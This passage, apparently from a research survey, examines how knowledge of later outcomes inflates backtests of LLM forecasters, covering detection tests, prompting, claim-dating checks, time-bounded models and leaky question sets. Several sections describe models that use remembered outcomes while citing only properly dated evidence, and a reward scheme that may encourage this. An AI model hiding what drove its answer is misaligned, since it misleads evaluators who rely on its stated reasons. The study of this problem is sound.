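The gain also depends on how surprising the outcome was. If there had been no recession, b would have been 0.09, so full recall could have gained at most 0.09. For a recession to which the model would have given a 0.95 probability without recall, full recall would gain only 0.0025. Two backtests with the same share of leaked answers can therefore be inflated by very different amounts.

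Leaked information can mislead a model, but the formula rules this out by assuming that w is between 0 and 1. Suppose the statistical office's January 2025 figure shows a recession, the March revision removes it, and the tester marks answers by the revised figure. A model trained on many articles about the January figure will move towards the wrong answer, so leakage will lower its score.

### A jump at the cutoff, or a clean model for comparison

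One remedy uses a known cutoff. Honest knowledge should fade gradually as questions get later, whereas a model's memory of outcomes ends at the cutoff. A sudden rise in error at exactly that date therefore indicates leakage:

J = (error just after the cutoff) − (error just before it)

If the error is 0.13 just before the cutoff and 0.17 just after, the leakage there is 0.04. Economists call this a *regression discontinuity*.

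The method measures leakage only near the cutoff. Extending the result to earlier questions requires a guess about how the model's error without recall changes over time. When Zhang and Stadie tried this with GPT-4o on programming problems, different reasonable curves gave corrections from −0.175 to +0.172. The jump at the cutoff can also understate leakage. Developers may not yet have collected much text about the last events before the cutoff, and some questions that resolve just after it already have a nearly certain answer, such as an election in which one candidate has a decisive lead in the polls.

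The other remedy, which economists call *difference-in-differences*, compares the model with a second one that has not seen any of the outcomes. In an invented example, the tested model's error rises from 0.12 before its cutoff to 0.17 after it, while the clean model's error rises from 0.18 to 0.20 on the same mix of questions. The clean model's increase of 0.02 cannot come from leakage. Subtracting it from the tested model's increase of 0.05 leaves 0.03, the amount by which leakage lowered the earlier error. The corrected error for the earlier period is therefore 0.12 + 0.03 = 0.15.

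The clean model may be better or worse overall than the tested model, but without leakage, the performance of both must change over time in the same way. An old, weak model may have so little information about either period that it shows no recency effect, and the tester will then mistake the other model's recency effect for leakage. Zhang and Stadie demonstrated this with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. The estimated leakage was 0.020 with GPT-5 as the clean model and 0.055 with GPT-3.5-Turbo, whose training ended in 2021, although neither figure was statistically significant.

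Neither remedy needs the assumption that leaked information never misleads. Both measure its net effect, with any harm subtracted from the help.

### Planting leakage in twin models

To check the methods where they knew the truth, Zhang and Stadie further trained two versions of the Qwen3.5 base model on 95 million tokens of text, which included news-style documents about 988 forecasting questions. Both versions got the same text, except that the first version's documents stated how each question had turned out and the second's left the outcomes out, so the second version learned about the topics but not the answers. For each question, the researchers included 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 copies of the document, chosen at random.

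The twin that had read the outcomes did no better than the other on questions with no copies (a difference of −0.003). One copy improved its Brier score by about 0.01, 16 copies by about 0.04, and 64 copies by 0.063. Zhang and Stadie estimate that even 64 copies moved its forecasts only 42% of the way to the outcome. The size of the effect may be specific to this kind of further training. They also reanalysed the Hubble models, which other researchers had trained from scratch with test questions inserted in the training text. In those models, 16 copies raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points and 256 copies by about 40, but the tests had no dates, so they don't measure the effect of recency.

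The experiment also tested the claim that leakage helps most on hard questions. The table shows the improvement in Brier score with 64 copies and the formula's prediction, for two ways of sorting the questions by difficulty.

| How the questions were sorted | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the clean twin's error: observed | 0.019 | 0.055 | 0.112 |
| By the clean twin's error: predicted | 0.013 | 0.044 | 0.185 |
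| By the crowd's uncertainty beforehand: observed | 0.068 | 0.068 | 0.053 |
| By the crowd's uncertainty beforehand: predicted | 0.054 | 0.069 | 0.127 |

In the first sorting, the gain rises steeply with difficulty. However, the gain is the clean twin's error minus the other twin's, so picking the questions where the clean twin did worst tends to make the gain look large. Sorting by the crowd's uncertainty avoids this because it does not use the outcome, and the gain then no longer rises. Zhang and Stadie regard the second sorting as confirming their conclusion, but it better supports another of their findings, that the model used leaked answers less on hard questions, so the formula overstates the gain there. A tester cannot assume from this experiment that scores are most inflated on the most uncertain questions.

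The jump at the cutoff was in the right place but too large. Within 90 days of the artificial cutoff, it was 0.052 for the twin trained on the planted outcomes and 0.012 for the clean one, while the true average gain per question was only 0.024. Part of the excess arose because 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", which made the first twin more likely to answer "no" to any question. This did little harm on the earlier questions, where "no" was usually right, but it worsened the later scores and so widened the gap. A jump therefore measures the total effect of the leaked text on both sides of the cutoff, and subtracting it from a score would overcorrect.

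The evidence that the remedies work better than the simple before-and-after check when recency is strong comes from simulated forecasts whose accuracy faded smoothly with distance from the cutoff. Without leakage, the estimated jump in these simulations was close to zero. The twins do not provide such evidence, because the clean twin's scores before and after the cutoff differed by only 0.001, so the simple check would also have classified both twins correctly.

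### Results on leading models

On the forecasting questions, Zhang and Stadie ran two sets of tests on leading models. The first set tested for a jump at each model's own cutoff, relative to two models with later cutoffs. The second compared scores before and after July 2025, with GPT-5 as the clean model. None of the nine results was significantly positive. The last column gives the smallest effect each test had an 80% chance of detecting.

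| Test | Model | Estimated leakage | Detection limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump at own cutoff | DeepSeek-V3.1 | −0.009 | 0.077 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | +0.022 | 0.111 |
| | GPT-5.4 | −0.051 | 0.098 |
| | GPT-5.5 | +0.034 | 0.053 |
| Comparison with GPT-5 | Qwen3.5 | +0.020 | 0.098 |
| | Kimi-K2.6 | −0.016 | 0.047 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.034 | 0.062 |
| | GLM-4.7 | −0.031 | 0.052 |
| | MiniMax-M3 | 0.000 | 0.046 |

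These results are weak evidence of clean backtests. In the twin experiment, the jump was 0.040 larger for the twin with planted outcomes than for the clean twin. That difference is below every limit in the table, so none of the nine tests could reliably have detected leakage that small. The results for DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7 were significantly negative, which suggests that subtracting GPT-5's change removed too much, and the same error could hide leakage in the other models. Qwen3.5's developer gives only a year as the cutoff, so both sides of July 2025 may fall within the model's training period. The test would not detect leakage spread evenly over that period.

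A more sensitive test did find a drop in GPT-5.5's advantage over two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-Mini, around GPT-5.5's stated cutoff of December 2025. Zhang and Stadie compared its backtest answers with forecasts the earlier models had submitted to ForecastBench, the public source of the questions, before the outcomes existed. The advantage fell by 0.078, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.057 to 0.124.

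To read this as leakage, one has to accept three assumptions:

- **The archived forecasts contain no leakage.** This is safe, because the models made them before the questions resolved.
- **Without leakage, GPT-5.5's advantage would not have changed around the cutoff.** After the cutoff it changed by only 0.0015 a month, and correcting for that lowers the jump to 0.074.
- **The stated cutoff is correct to within about a month.** Moving the assumed date 30 or 60 days later gives roughly the smaller jumps that a single cutoff in December would produce. Moving it 60 days earlier does not, but only 18 questions then remain on the early side.

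The main estimate uses only 60 questions from before the cutoff, against 339 from after it. The method also gives false alarms, such as a significant jump of 0.030 for GPT-5.5 on 1 April 2026, when there was no cutoff. In other checks, the false jumps reached 0.048. The December jump, which Zhang and Stadie call a "contamination footprint, not an accusation", is larger than all of these, so leakage is the most likely explanation, though its size is much less certain.

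They also ran the jump test on LiveCodeBench, where they expected to find leakage. They compared each model's first-attempt success rate with that of models whose cutoffs fell in 2025. GPT-4o's success rate dropped by 9.0 percentage points more than the comparison models' at its October 2023 cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's dropped by 9.5 points more at its April 2024 cutoff. Neither model had a significant jump at the other dates they tried. GPT-4o's result held up after they adjusted for problem difficulty, but Claude's became borderline.

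This is a weaker check than the twins, because nobody had planted the leakage. The earlier evidence of contamination on LiveCodeBench included the same kind of score drop. The method also failed on newer models. For GPT-5 it gave a significantly negative result of −11.9 points, because the comparison models improved more than GPT-5 did on the later problems. Zhang and Stadie accept that the comparison was invalid there.

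### Comparing with models that could not have known

A tester can also check for recall directly by asking about an outcome without supplying anything to forecast it from. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave models only the name of a quarter between 2000 and 2024 and asked whether the first published figure for US economic growth was above 2%. They measured AUC, which here is the probability that a model ranks a quarter with growth above 2% ahead of one without.

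A model can have an AUC above 0.5 without remembering the answers. Arunkumar and colleagues tested this with *time-bounded models*, which their developers train from scratch only on text that existed before a chosen date. One whose training text ended in 2011 had an AUC of 0.64 on all the quarters and about 0.60 on those from 2012 onwards, whose outcomes it could not have known. Its general associations with dates and eras happened to match periods of strong or weak growth. On a similar question, whether the US central bank had raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, a set of time-bounded models reached 0.79, although they could not have known the answers. The researchers drew no conclusions about memory from that question.

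On the growth question, seven ordinary models had AUCs between 0.66 and 0.83. For comparison, the researchers tested each quarter on a time-bounded model whose training had ended too early to include that quarter's outcome, and the resulting AUC was 0.48. Six of the seven ordinary models beat this by a statistically significant margin, after correction for seven comparisons. The ordinary models seem to have memorized which years had strong growth. Too few years had both strong and weak quarters to show whether the models had memorized individual quarters.

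Arunkumar and colleagues also tried *membership tests*, which use the probability a model assigns to a document's wording to estimate whether the model was trained on it. They ran the tests on the central bank's statements and minutes and checked the results against OLMo-2's searchable training data. The scores mostly reflected the age and type of the document. Among documents of the same type and year, the scores barely separated those in the training data from the rest, with an AUC of 0.54.

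Remembering which years were good may not improve a forecast. To measure the effect, the researchers had each model read the central bank's latest document and fed its assessment into a statistical forecast of growth in the current quarter. They made 150 such forecasts for 2012 to 2024, using point-in-time economic data. With models that could have known the outcomes, the forecast error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than with time-bounded models. The test found no effect of memory, but it could reliably detect only reductions of about 9% to 13%, so a modest effect remains possible. The statistical forecast was also poorly suited to the test, because even without any text it did no better than the average of past growth.

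The evidence of memory is also weakened by differences in size and amount of training, which may explain part of the gap between the time-bounded and ordinary models. The time-bounded models have about 1.5 billion parameters, while most of the ordinary ones are larger, up to 14 billion. Arunkumar and colleagues also compared the ordinary models with a small model from the time-bounded series whose training data ran to the end of 2024, past nearly all the outcomes. None of the seven ordinary models was significantly better than this one after the correction. The one ordinary model of about the same size scored 0.66, against 0.64 for the small model.

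## Models told to forget the future, and models that never saw it

Subtracting leakage from a score is difficult, so testers also try to keep later knowledge out of the forecast. In the recession example, the forecast without leakage was 0.3. A model whose training text ends in February 2024 *lacks* later knowledge, so any forecast it gives is free of leakage. A model whose training text runs to June 2025 has later knowledge but might *not use* it, and would then also answer 0.3. Or it might answer 0.6 because of what it learned about the autumn 2024 redundancies, but *not mention* them and explain the figure entirely by the February factory orders.

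A backtest is valid if the model does not know what happened after the forecast date, or does not use that knowledge, because its forecast is then what it would have been on that date. The model's explanation does not reliably show whether it used later knowledge, since it may use later facts without mentioning them or mention them without changing its forecast.

A developer can keep later knowledge out of a model by controlling its training text, but it is much harder to show that a model does not use knowledge it has.

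### Telling the model what day it is

The easiest method is to tell the model to answer as of a certain date and use nothing later. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four tasks. Models had to predict a large technology company's share price a year ahead, give the exact date of an unforeseeable event, list facts about a Wikipedia topic, and name notable computer-science papers published before a certain day. On the first two tasks, *ExAnte* counted only cases in which the model could produce the answer when asked directly, because a model cannot leak information it never learned.

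The table shows the leakage rate in per cent when the prompt only set the date, and then when it also forbade later information.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price | 86.6 → 7.2 | 86.6 → 43.9 | 36.2 → 5.9 |
| Event one week after the as-of date | 67.3 → 38.0 | 60.3 → 26.7 | 97.4 → 97.7 |
| Event one year after the as-of date | 12.1 → 3.5 | 27.9 → 1.9 | 86.1 → 71.7 |
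| Wikipedia facts | 12.5 → 10.2 | 19.8 → 20.8 | 13.8 → 14.0 |
| Notable papers | 82.0 → 86.1 | 66.2 → 80.5 | 78.4 → 77.3 |

The instruction helped a lot with share prices but made no useful difference for papers. Asking the model to check its own answer and try again often worked better, but no prompt brought the rate for papers below 38%.

A share-price prediction counted as leaked if it came within 3% of the real price. If a forecaster who did not know the real price made errors with a standard deviation of 30%, about 8% of the forecasts would land that close by chance, so GPT-4o's 7.2% may contain no leakage. But the low rate does not mean that GPT-4o had stopped using what it knew about the real price, because a model can also avoid that price by giving an absurd one. The average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts rose from 72 to 491 dollars.

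The event task has a different weakness. Asking what day the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground presupposes that it did, so nobody could have asked the question beforehand. The only correct response is to decline to answer. This tests whether a model follows an instruction, which is different from testing whether its forecasts are free of later information.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the TiC-LM researchers, measured the effect on forecasts directly in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*. They gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus and told them to use only what was known before 1 January 2023. Of these questions, 201 had resolved before the earliest of the models' training cutoffs and 276 after the latest. The researchers reasoned that if the instruction worked, models would do equally well on both sets. It closed 48% of the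 gap in Brier score between the two sets. On business questions it closed 91%, but on politics and geopolitics only 33%, possibly because elections and wars receive so much coverage.

Even forecasts made without knowledge of the outcomes would probably be worse on the later set, however, so equal scores should not be expected. In January 2023, the earlier questions were at most about 15 months from resolution and the later ones at least two years. Li and colleagues found that the two sets were about equally hard for people, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243, but those people had current news and forecast during the first two weeks after each question opened. Their scores therefore cannot correct for the longer time between forecast and resolution that the models faced on the later set.

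The stronger evidence is that each model's errors rose at its own cutoff. GPT-5.1's Brier score worsened by about 0.13 at its cutoff in September 2024, and DeepSeek-V3.2's by about 0.17 at its cutoff around January 2025. Growing distance from 2023 would have raised the errors gradually, and at the same time for both models. The models therefore still used some knowledge of the outcomes after being told to forget it, even if 52% is a poor estimate of how much.

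### Reminding the model before it answers

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to strengthen the instruction by having the model write two sentences before answering, first one restating its cutoff and then one listing relevant facts from before the cutoff with their years. They tested this on three existing question sets, about past events, words whose meaning has changed, and situations that a later event affected. On the last set, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 50.5% with the plain instruction to 66.4%. Asking it to think step by step lowered the rate to 25.1%, perhaps because longer reasoning brought up the later event. Across three models and the three sets, the two sentences together beat the plain instruction in eight of nine cases.

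They also built a benchmark from 900 historical events since the thirteenth century. For each one, they asked the model whether an event with that name had ever occurred, and set the cutoff between zero and nine years before it did. Llama 3.3 answered correctly 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% with both sentences. However, the correct answer with a cutoff in place is always "no", so a prompt that only made the model say "no" more often would score just as well.

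Success on this benchmark may even depend on later knowledge. A model told that it is 1810 can deny that the Battle of Waterloo has happened by recalling that it took place in 1815. A model that had never seen the name would have no date to compare with the cutoff. Such prompts can be useful for role-play or historical simulation, where the answer itself is what matters. In a backtest, the tester needs to know what determined the model's probability, and can learn little about that from a higher rate of denials.

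### Hiding names and dates

A tester can make a case hard to recognise instead of asking the model to ignore what it knows about it. The recession question is then about "country X" in "year 0", and the news articles refer to "the central bank" and "a large carmaker". If the model cannot tell which country and year are involved, it cannot recall the outcome.

Hiding the names of countries and companies removes information that a real forecaster would have had. Inflation of 9% is far more unusual in Switzerland than in Turkey, and "a large carmaker" could be a healthy exporter or a firm that has needed three rescues. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, give this loss of information as a reason to prefer other methods.

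Hiding the date can also fail without the tester noticing. If the input shows economic output falling by a fifth in one quarter and recovering in the next, the year is almost certainly 2020. Removing the figures would prevent recognition but also remove most of the evidence a forecast should use. Unusual cases are the easiest to recognise, and they are often the ones a tester cares about most.

To check whether a model still recognizes a case with the names removed, the tester can ask it to guess the country and year, and drop the cases it gets right. To measure how much removing names lowers accuracy, the tester can ask questions about events after the training cutoff, with and without names. The model can't have seen those outcomes in training, so any drop in accuracy comes from removing the names.

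### Admitting only dated claims

*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* proposes a stricter procedure called TimeSPEC. It checks the reasons for a forecast one at a time:

1. The model searches the web with a date filter, then drafts a forecast and an explanation.
2. A checker splits the explanation into single claims. It passes timeless statements and rejects types of claim that always involve the future. For the rest, it searches for the earliest date on which the claim was public. It reads vague dates late, so "2023" becomes 31 December 2023.
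3. If any claim fails, the model runs new searches and writes a new draft, keeping the claims that passed.
4. The checker examines the new draft in the same way.
5. The model makes its final forecast from a prompt that contains only the question and the claims that passed.

The paper measures leakage by influence, so that a passing mention counts for less than a decisive fact. It shows the model many different subsets of the claims and averages how much the forecast's score changes when a given claim joins. This average is the claim's *Shapley value*, a measure from game theory for dividing a result among those who contributed to it. With φᵢ for the value of claim i, and ℓᵢ equal to 1 if the claim dates from after the as-of date and 0 otherwise, the leakage rate is

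Σ |φᵢ| ℓᵢ / Σ |φᵢ|

If three claims have values of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, and only the most influential one is too recent, the rate is 50%, although two of the three claims are clean.

On 1,942 questions that resolved before the models' cutoffs, the leakage rates were as follows, with Brier scores in brackets.

| Method | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date in the prompt | 5.2% (0.195) | 2.7% (0.132) | 1.0% (0.161) |
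| Date-filtered search | 13.1% (0.146) | 8.9% (0.122) | 4.7% (0.158) |
| TimeSPEC | 1.8% (0.161) | 1.0% (0.126) | 0.8% (0.161) |

TimeSPEC kept some of the benefit of search and removed most of the late claims that search introduced. On 827 questions from after the training cutoffs, where nothing could leak from memory, the measured leakage rate without search was between 0.2% and 0.6%, so false positives are rare.

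A harder test asked Qwen3.5 to rank five companies from the same sector, as of 1 December 2019, by their returns over the next six months, a period that included the start of the pandemic. On a scale where random ranking scores 0.5 on average, the model scored 0.704 with the date in the prompt and 0.613 with TimeSPEC. The paper describes the lower score as what an honest analyst could have achieved, but nobody tested how well such an analyst would do. Even with TimeSPEC, 12.2% of the influence came from claims that were too recent. On predictions of US Supreme Court rulings, all the methods scored between 0.813 and 0.835, presumably because the relevant precedents had long been public.

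### Training a model to hold back

TimeSPEC repeats its checks for every question and leaves the model unchanged. *TEMPO*, from the same research group, uses reinforcement learning to train the model to select early evidence by itself. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce answers that earn a high reward.

1. For each training question, the model writes a group of answers. Each answer lists its evidence with dates, reasons from that evidence and ends in a prediction.
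2. A separate language model checks the dates and counts the claims in each answer that are too recent.
3. If any answer in the group contains such a claim, accuracy counts for nothing in the whole group. An answer with n late claims earns e^(−0.5n), which is 1 for none, 0.61 for one and 0.37 for two.
4. If every answer is clean, each one earns a reward for accuracy. The reward shrinks if the answer ignores its own evidence, relies on too narrow a range of it or gives too little reasoning.
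5. The training makes answers that earned more than others in their group more likely, and the process repeats.

At the start, most of a leaky model's groups of answers fall under step 3. If each answer has a 10% chance of containing a late claim, only 43% of groups of eight contain none. As that chance falls, more groups earn rewards for accuracy, and nobody has to decide when to switch from one goal to the other. The paper also rejects the simpler option of adding the two rewards, because differences in accuracy would outweigh the penalty for late claims.

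The researchers trained two Qwen models on stock rankings, athletes' salaries and court rulings. Before training, with only the date in the prompt, 2.1% to 12.7% of the models' claims were too recent for that date. After training, 0.6% to 3.7% were. TimeSPEC did slightly better in five of the six combinations of model and task, but it needs several rounds of generation and search, while the trained models answer in a single pass.

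Accuracy rose in five of the six combinations, but the larger model's accuracy on share rankings fell from 0.690 to 0.630. The paper takes the remaining accuracy as evidence of real skill because it exceeds what the models scored on questions from after February 2026, whose outcomes they could not have known. On share rankings, the trained models scored 0.625 and 0.630, against 0.476 and 0.497 on the later questions.

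That comparison cannot separate skill from recall. The later scores come from the models before the training, on different companies and months. The same difference would appear if the models used memories of the pandemic without stating them. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* itself argues that a model that ranks shares well over that period is probably using later knowledge. A fairer check would also run the trained models on the later questions. If they still scored about 0.63, memory could not be the reason.

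### Knowledge that leaves no trace in the reasons

TimeSPEC and TEMPO both check what the model writes down. Knowledge of later events can affect a forecast without appearing in the text, most simply by changing which evidence the model cites. In February 2024, newspapers might have reported both falling factory orders and strong hiring. A model that has learned of a later recession could cite the factory orders and leave out the hiring. Every claim would have a source from before the forecast date, so a checker would pass them all.

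The final step of TimeSPEC has the same gap. Its prompt contains only approved claims, but the model that evaluates them was still trained on later text. The paper acknowledges that its method blocks later knowledge without removing it.

TEMPO's rewards could make the problem worse. The training questions predate the models' cutoffs, so the models may remember some of the answers. An answer that uses the remembered outcome and supports it with properly dated evidence earns the full reward for accuracy and no penalty. The paper does not show that this happens, but the reward encourages it wherever the model's memory is more accurate than its judgement.

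Li and colleagues found signs of such hidden use in models that had received only an instruction. They used GPT-4o to check the models' written reasoning for references to anything after January 2023, and its labels matched human ones on 94% of 36 examples. It found no such references in 98.8% of explanations from models trained specifically to reason, and in 98.2% of those from other models. The jumps in error at the cutoffs of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which were 0.13 and 0.17, come from this same setting. Since a Brier score lies between 0 and 1, explanations with visible references could account for at most 0.02 of either jump if they made up under 2% of the total.

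The gap between earlier and later questions was also larger for the models trained to reason (0.097, against 0.067 for the others). Li and colleagues suggest that such training teaches models to build acceptable arguments for answers they already have. But one group had only three models and the other six, so the difference may equally reflect the choice of models.

Individual explanations don't settle whether a model used knowledge of the outcome. In one example, a Gemini model put the chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024 at 4%, noting that such ceasefires are rare. Knowledge of the outcome may have influenced this answer, but a careful person could have written the same thing in January 2023.

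If a check of stated reasons finds a late claim that moved the forecast, the backtest is therefore compromised. A tester who finds no such claim has ruled out only visible leakage and still needs to compare scores, for example by looking for a jump at the cutoff or by using a clean model.

### Models trained only on the past

Time-bounded models are trained only on text from before a cutoff date, so they have no later text to draw on. The ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT series, built by He and colleagues, each include one model for every year from 1999 to 2024. ChronoBERT fills in missing words and suits tasks such as classification, while ChronoGPT continues a text. The researchers trained the first model in each series on text from before 2000, then made each later model by training the previous one on another year of text. Someone testing forecasts for 2015 would use the model whose training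 text stops at the end of 2014.

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *DATEDGPT*, trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each has 1.3 billion parameters, about ten times as many as ChronoGPT, and was trained on about 100 billion tokens.

Other projects go back much further. StoriesLM, a model of historical news, has versions with training data ending as late as 1963, and TypewriterLM's data stops in 1913. Ranke-4B and Wieszcz-XIX are also historical models. A model whose data ends in 1913 cannot have learned how the First World War turned out, so researchers can test it on a century of later events. However, early cutoffs leave little text for training. Even for 1999, He and colleagues worked with only 7 billion tokens, and trained the first ChronoBERT on them for more than 70 passes.

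### How later text still gets in

The guarantee holds only if the documents are dated correctly. A web page dated 1998 may include a paragraph added in 2010, and a novel dated 1900 may include a preface written for a 1950 reprint. Selecting text by publication date, as He and colleagues did, risks such errors. Yan and colleagues instead used the date on which a web archive copied each page. A copy can't contain text written after that date, but many of the copied pages are old, so the models' knowledge is more out of date than their cutoffs suggest. In a backtest, this is a safer error than letting in later text.

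Quality filters can also leak later knowledge, though less visibly. He and colleagues filtered their old text with the classifier from FineWeb-Edu, a 2024 project that scores web pages for educational value, and Yan and colleagues started from FineWeb-Edu's filtered collection. Such a filter selects old text by a modern standard, even though it adds no later text. If it favoured pages about technologies that later succeeded, the training data for a model with a 1999 cutoff would cover those technologies more heavily than what a reader saw in 1999. For this reason, the TiC-LM researchers left out a filter trained on later data. Neither He's group nor Yan's measured the effect of its filtering.

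The last route opens when developers turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions. They usually train it on sample questions and answers written by people or by a current model, and either can slip in later facts. Yan and colleagues wrote a separate set for each year as follows:

1. A small modern model scores documents from that year's training data, and the researchers keep the best.
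2. A large modern model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, turns each document into questions and answers. It may use only content from that document and a fixed list of words such as pronouns and conjunctions.
3. A program checks each result and deletes those that break the rule.

This left about 60,000 questions and answers per year. The rule stops a modern model from adding a name or term that the document does not contain. It is less effective when the model can express later knowledge in the document's own words. For example, if a document asks whether a bank will survive or fail, the model could answer that it will fail without breaking the rule. The model also chooses which questions to ask, and may prefer subjects that later became important.

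He and colleagues tested ChronoBERT by asking it to fill in the name of the president inaugurated after various US elections. No version gave the right name when the answer was a first-term president inaugurated after its cutoff. But the 1999 version also gave Roosevelt for the 1992 election, which its training text should have covered, so some of its failures on later elections may reflect weak general knowledge rather than a lack of later text. Yan and colleagues tested their models by measuring perplexity on company news from successive quarters. Perplexity began to rise steadily around 2020 for the model whose training data ends that year, and the other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs. This is good evidence that the training data didn't include a large amount of later text, but an average over many headlines could hide the effect of a few stray documents.

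### Two answers from the stock market

Both groups used their models to measure how much later knowledge inflates forecasts of share prices. He and colleagues call the bias modest, but Yan and colleagues report a large and highly significant advantage for models trained on data from the forecast period.

| | He and colleagues | Yan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Test period | 2008–2023 | 2014–2024 |
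| The model's task | Turn headlines into numbers, which a separate regression uses to predict the next day's return | Say whether a headline is good, bad or neutral for the share price |
| Time-bounded model | ChronoBERT: 4.80 | DatedGPT: 3.20 |
| Model that saw the period | Llama 3.1: 4.90 | Latest DatedGPT: 3.65 |

The last two rows give *Sharpe ratios*, a standard measure of return relative to its variability, for buying the shares with the best predictions and betting against those with the worst. The difference between 4.80 and 4.90 was not statistically significant. Llama 3.1 is more than 50 times as large as ChronoBERT, so the comparison mixes the effect of later knowledge with that of size. He and colleagues got better evidence by holding size constant. They ran every yearly version of ChronoBERT over the whole period, and the versions trained on data from more of that period did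 about as well as those trained on data from less of it.

Later knowledge could help little in this set-up, because the regression learned from past returns which kinds of headline move prices, and the language model only had to represent the text. StoriesLM reached a Sharpe ratio of 3.42 even though its training text ended in 1963 and so contained nothing about the companies' prospects in 2008. This suggests that most of the signal came from the headlines and the regression.

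Yan and colleagues asked the model itself for a verdict, which gives its memory a more direct influence. With clean models, a one-standard-deviation rise in the verdict was associated with a next-day return 28.3 basis points higher (a basis point is a hundredth of one per cent). With the latest model applied to all years, the figure was 33.0. By this simple comparison, exposure to the period raised the measured effect by about a sixth.

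Their headline figure is much larger, at 26.4 basis points, because it answers a different question. They split the later model's verdict into the clean model's verdict, s_f, and the difference between the two, s_b − s_f, and estimated

return = β₁ s_f + β₂ (s_b − s_f) + other terms

One standard deviation of the difference corresponds to a return of 26.4 basis points. This figure is not the amount by which a backtest with the later model overstates returns.

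A positive β₂ is also weak evidence of later knowledge. Rearranging the equation shows that β₂ is the weight on the later model's verdict when the clean model's verdict is also available. If two equally ignorant analysts read the same headline and each makes some mistakes the other doesn't, the second opinion adds information to the first, and β₂ is positive. Yan and colleagues would need to run the same regression with two clean models to see how much of the 26.4 remains.

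The plain comparison does not completely isolate the effect of later knowledge either. The 2024 model averaged 41.8 on general language tests, slightly above the 2013 model's 39.4, so it may also read headlines better. Yan and colleagues consider data quality an unlikely explanation, partly because every model learned from the same amount of text.

The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest. In both, models keep most of their performance without knowledge of later events. But both studies test predictions of next-day returns, for which the headline is the main evidence. Forecasting a recession ten months ahead depends more on what the model already knows, so neither study shows that leakage would be small there.

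### A clean model is a different model

A time-bounded model can show that a result does not depend on later knowledge, as StoriesLM does for headlines. But its results don't measure how well a different model, such as GPT-5.5, would have forecast a recession on 1 March 2024. A larger model might have done well on the recession question without any leakage, even if DatedGPT does badly. If the larger model does better, the tester cannot tell how much of its lead comes from skill and how much from having learned the outcome.

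The difference in ability is large. The question-answering versions of DatedGPT score between 23% and 26% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, which is about what guessing among four options would give. Yan and colleagues offer their models as a way to measure bias and say they do not aim to replace the leading commercial models.

The difference between an early and a late DatedGPT indicates only how much a model of 1.3 billion parameters gains from later text. A much larger model could gain more, because it may remember far more of its training data, or less, because it may reason better and so need its memory less.

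Training a large time-bounded model would close the gap, but each as-of date would require a separate one. Training one DatedGPT model took the equivalent of about 2,000 hours on one A100 GPU, and a leading commercial model takes vastly more. For early dates, too little text survives from before the cutoff to train a large model, even with enough money.

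## Past questions, past sources, and waiting for the answer

Even a model whose training text ends in February 2024 can pick up later information during the test. The tester's choice of questions may reveal answers, and the documents or files the model works with may include text from after the as-of date.

### Questions that can only have one answer

In 2021, someone could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She died in 2022, so a tester who builds a backtest in 2025 knows the answer and may include the question. Paleka and colleagues point out that the model can work out the answer too. The Queen would have turned 100 in 2026, so nobody could have confirmed a "yes" by 2025, and any answer the tester already has must be "no".

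The question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?" can resolve to "yes" at any time but can't resolve to "no" until 2036, so if it appears among the resolved questions in a backtest from the 2020s, the answer must be "yes". The question is from a dataset that Halawi and colleagues published in 2024, with questions that resolved between June 2023 and January 2024. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the dataset's questions had resolved early and could be answered this way, without forecasting. The same was true of at least 10% of the questions in PROPHET, a 2025 benchmark whose questions had all resolved by August 2024.

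A model can use this clue only if it realises it is in a backtest. The possible gain is still large compared with the differences testers try to measure. If the clue affects 10% of the questions and lowers the model's average Brier score on them from 0.2 to 0, its overall score improves by 0.02. In a backtest in *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), the best agent (a language model that can search and use other tools) was only 0.012 ahead of the second best.

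Two other datasets, one of them from an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, contain questions that a language model wrote from news articles. News mostly reports things that happened, often in detail that nobody would have thought to ask about beforehand. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. Anyone who knows that the questions come from news articles will lean towards "yes".

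To measure such shortcuts, Paleka and colleagues trained a small language model from 2021 on some of the questions and tested it on later ones, without giving it any documents. It correctly answered over 80% of the yes-or-no questions in one news-based dataset, where guessing would have scored 50%. On questions that people had written for the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold, it scored only 55% and 59%. The model could not have had information about the events, so most of its success on the news-based questions must have come from their wording.

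A program that writes questions from news articles will also miss some questions. If a company closes in early 2025, newspapers stop covering it, so the program will not write a question about its revenue that autumn. A forecaster in 2024 could well have been asked that question, and the correct answer was zero.

Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping a question only if the tester could verify every possible answer by the date of the test. The recession question passes for a test run in the summer of 2025, because the January 2025 figure would have settled it either way. "Will there be a recession before 2030?" fails, even if a recession has already happened. The rule removes many long-range questions, which are already scarce.

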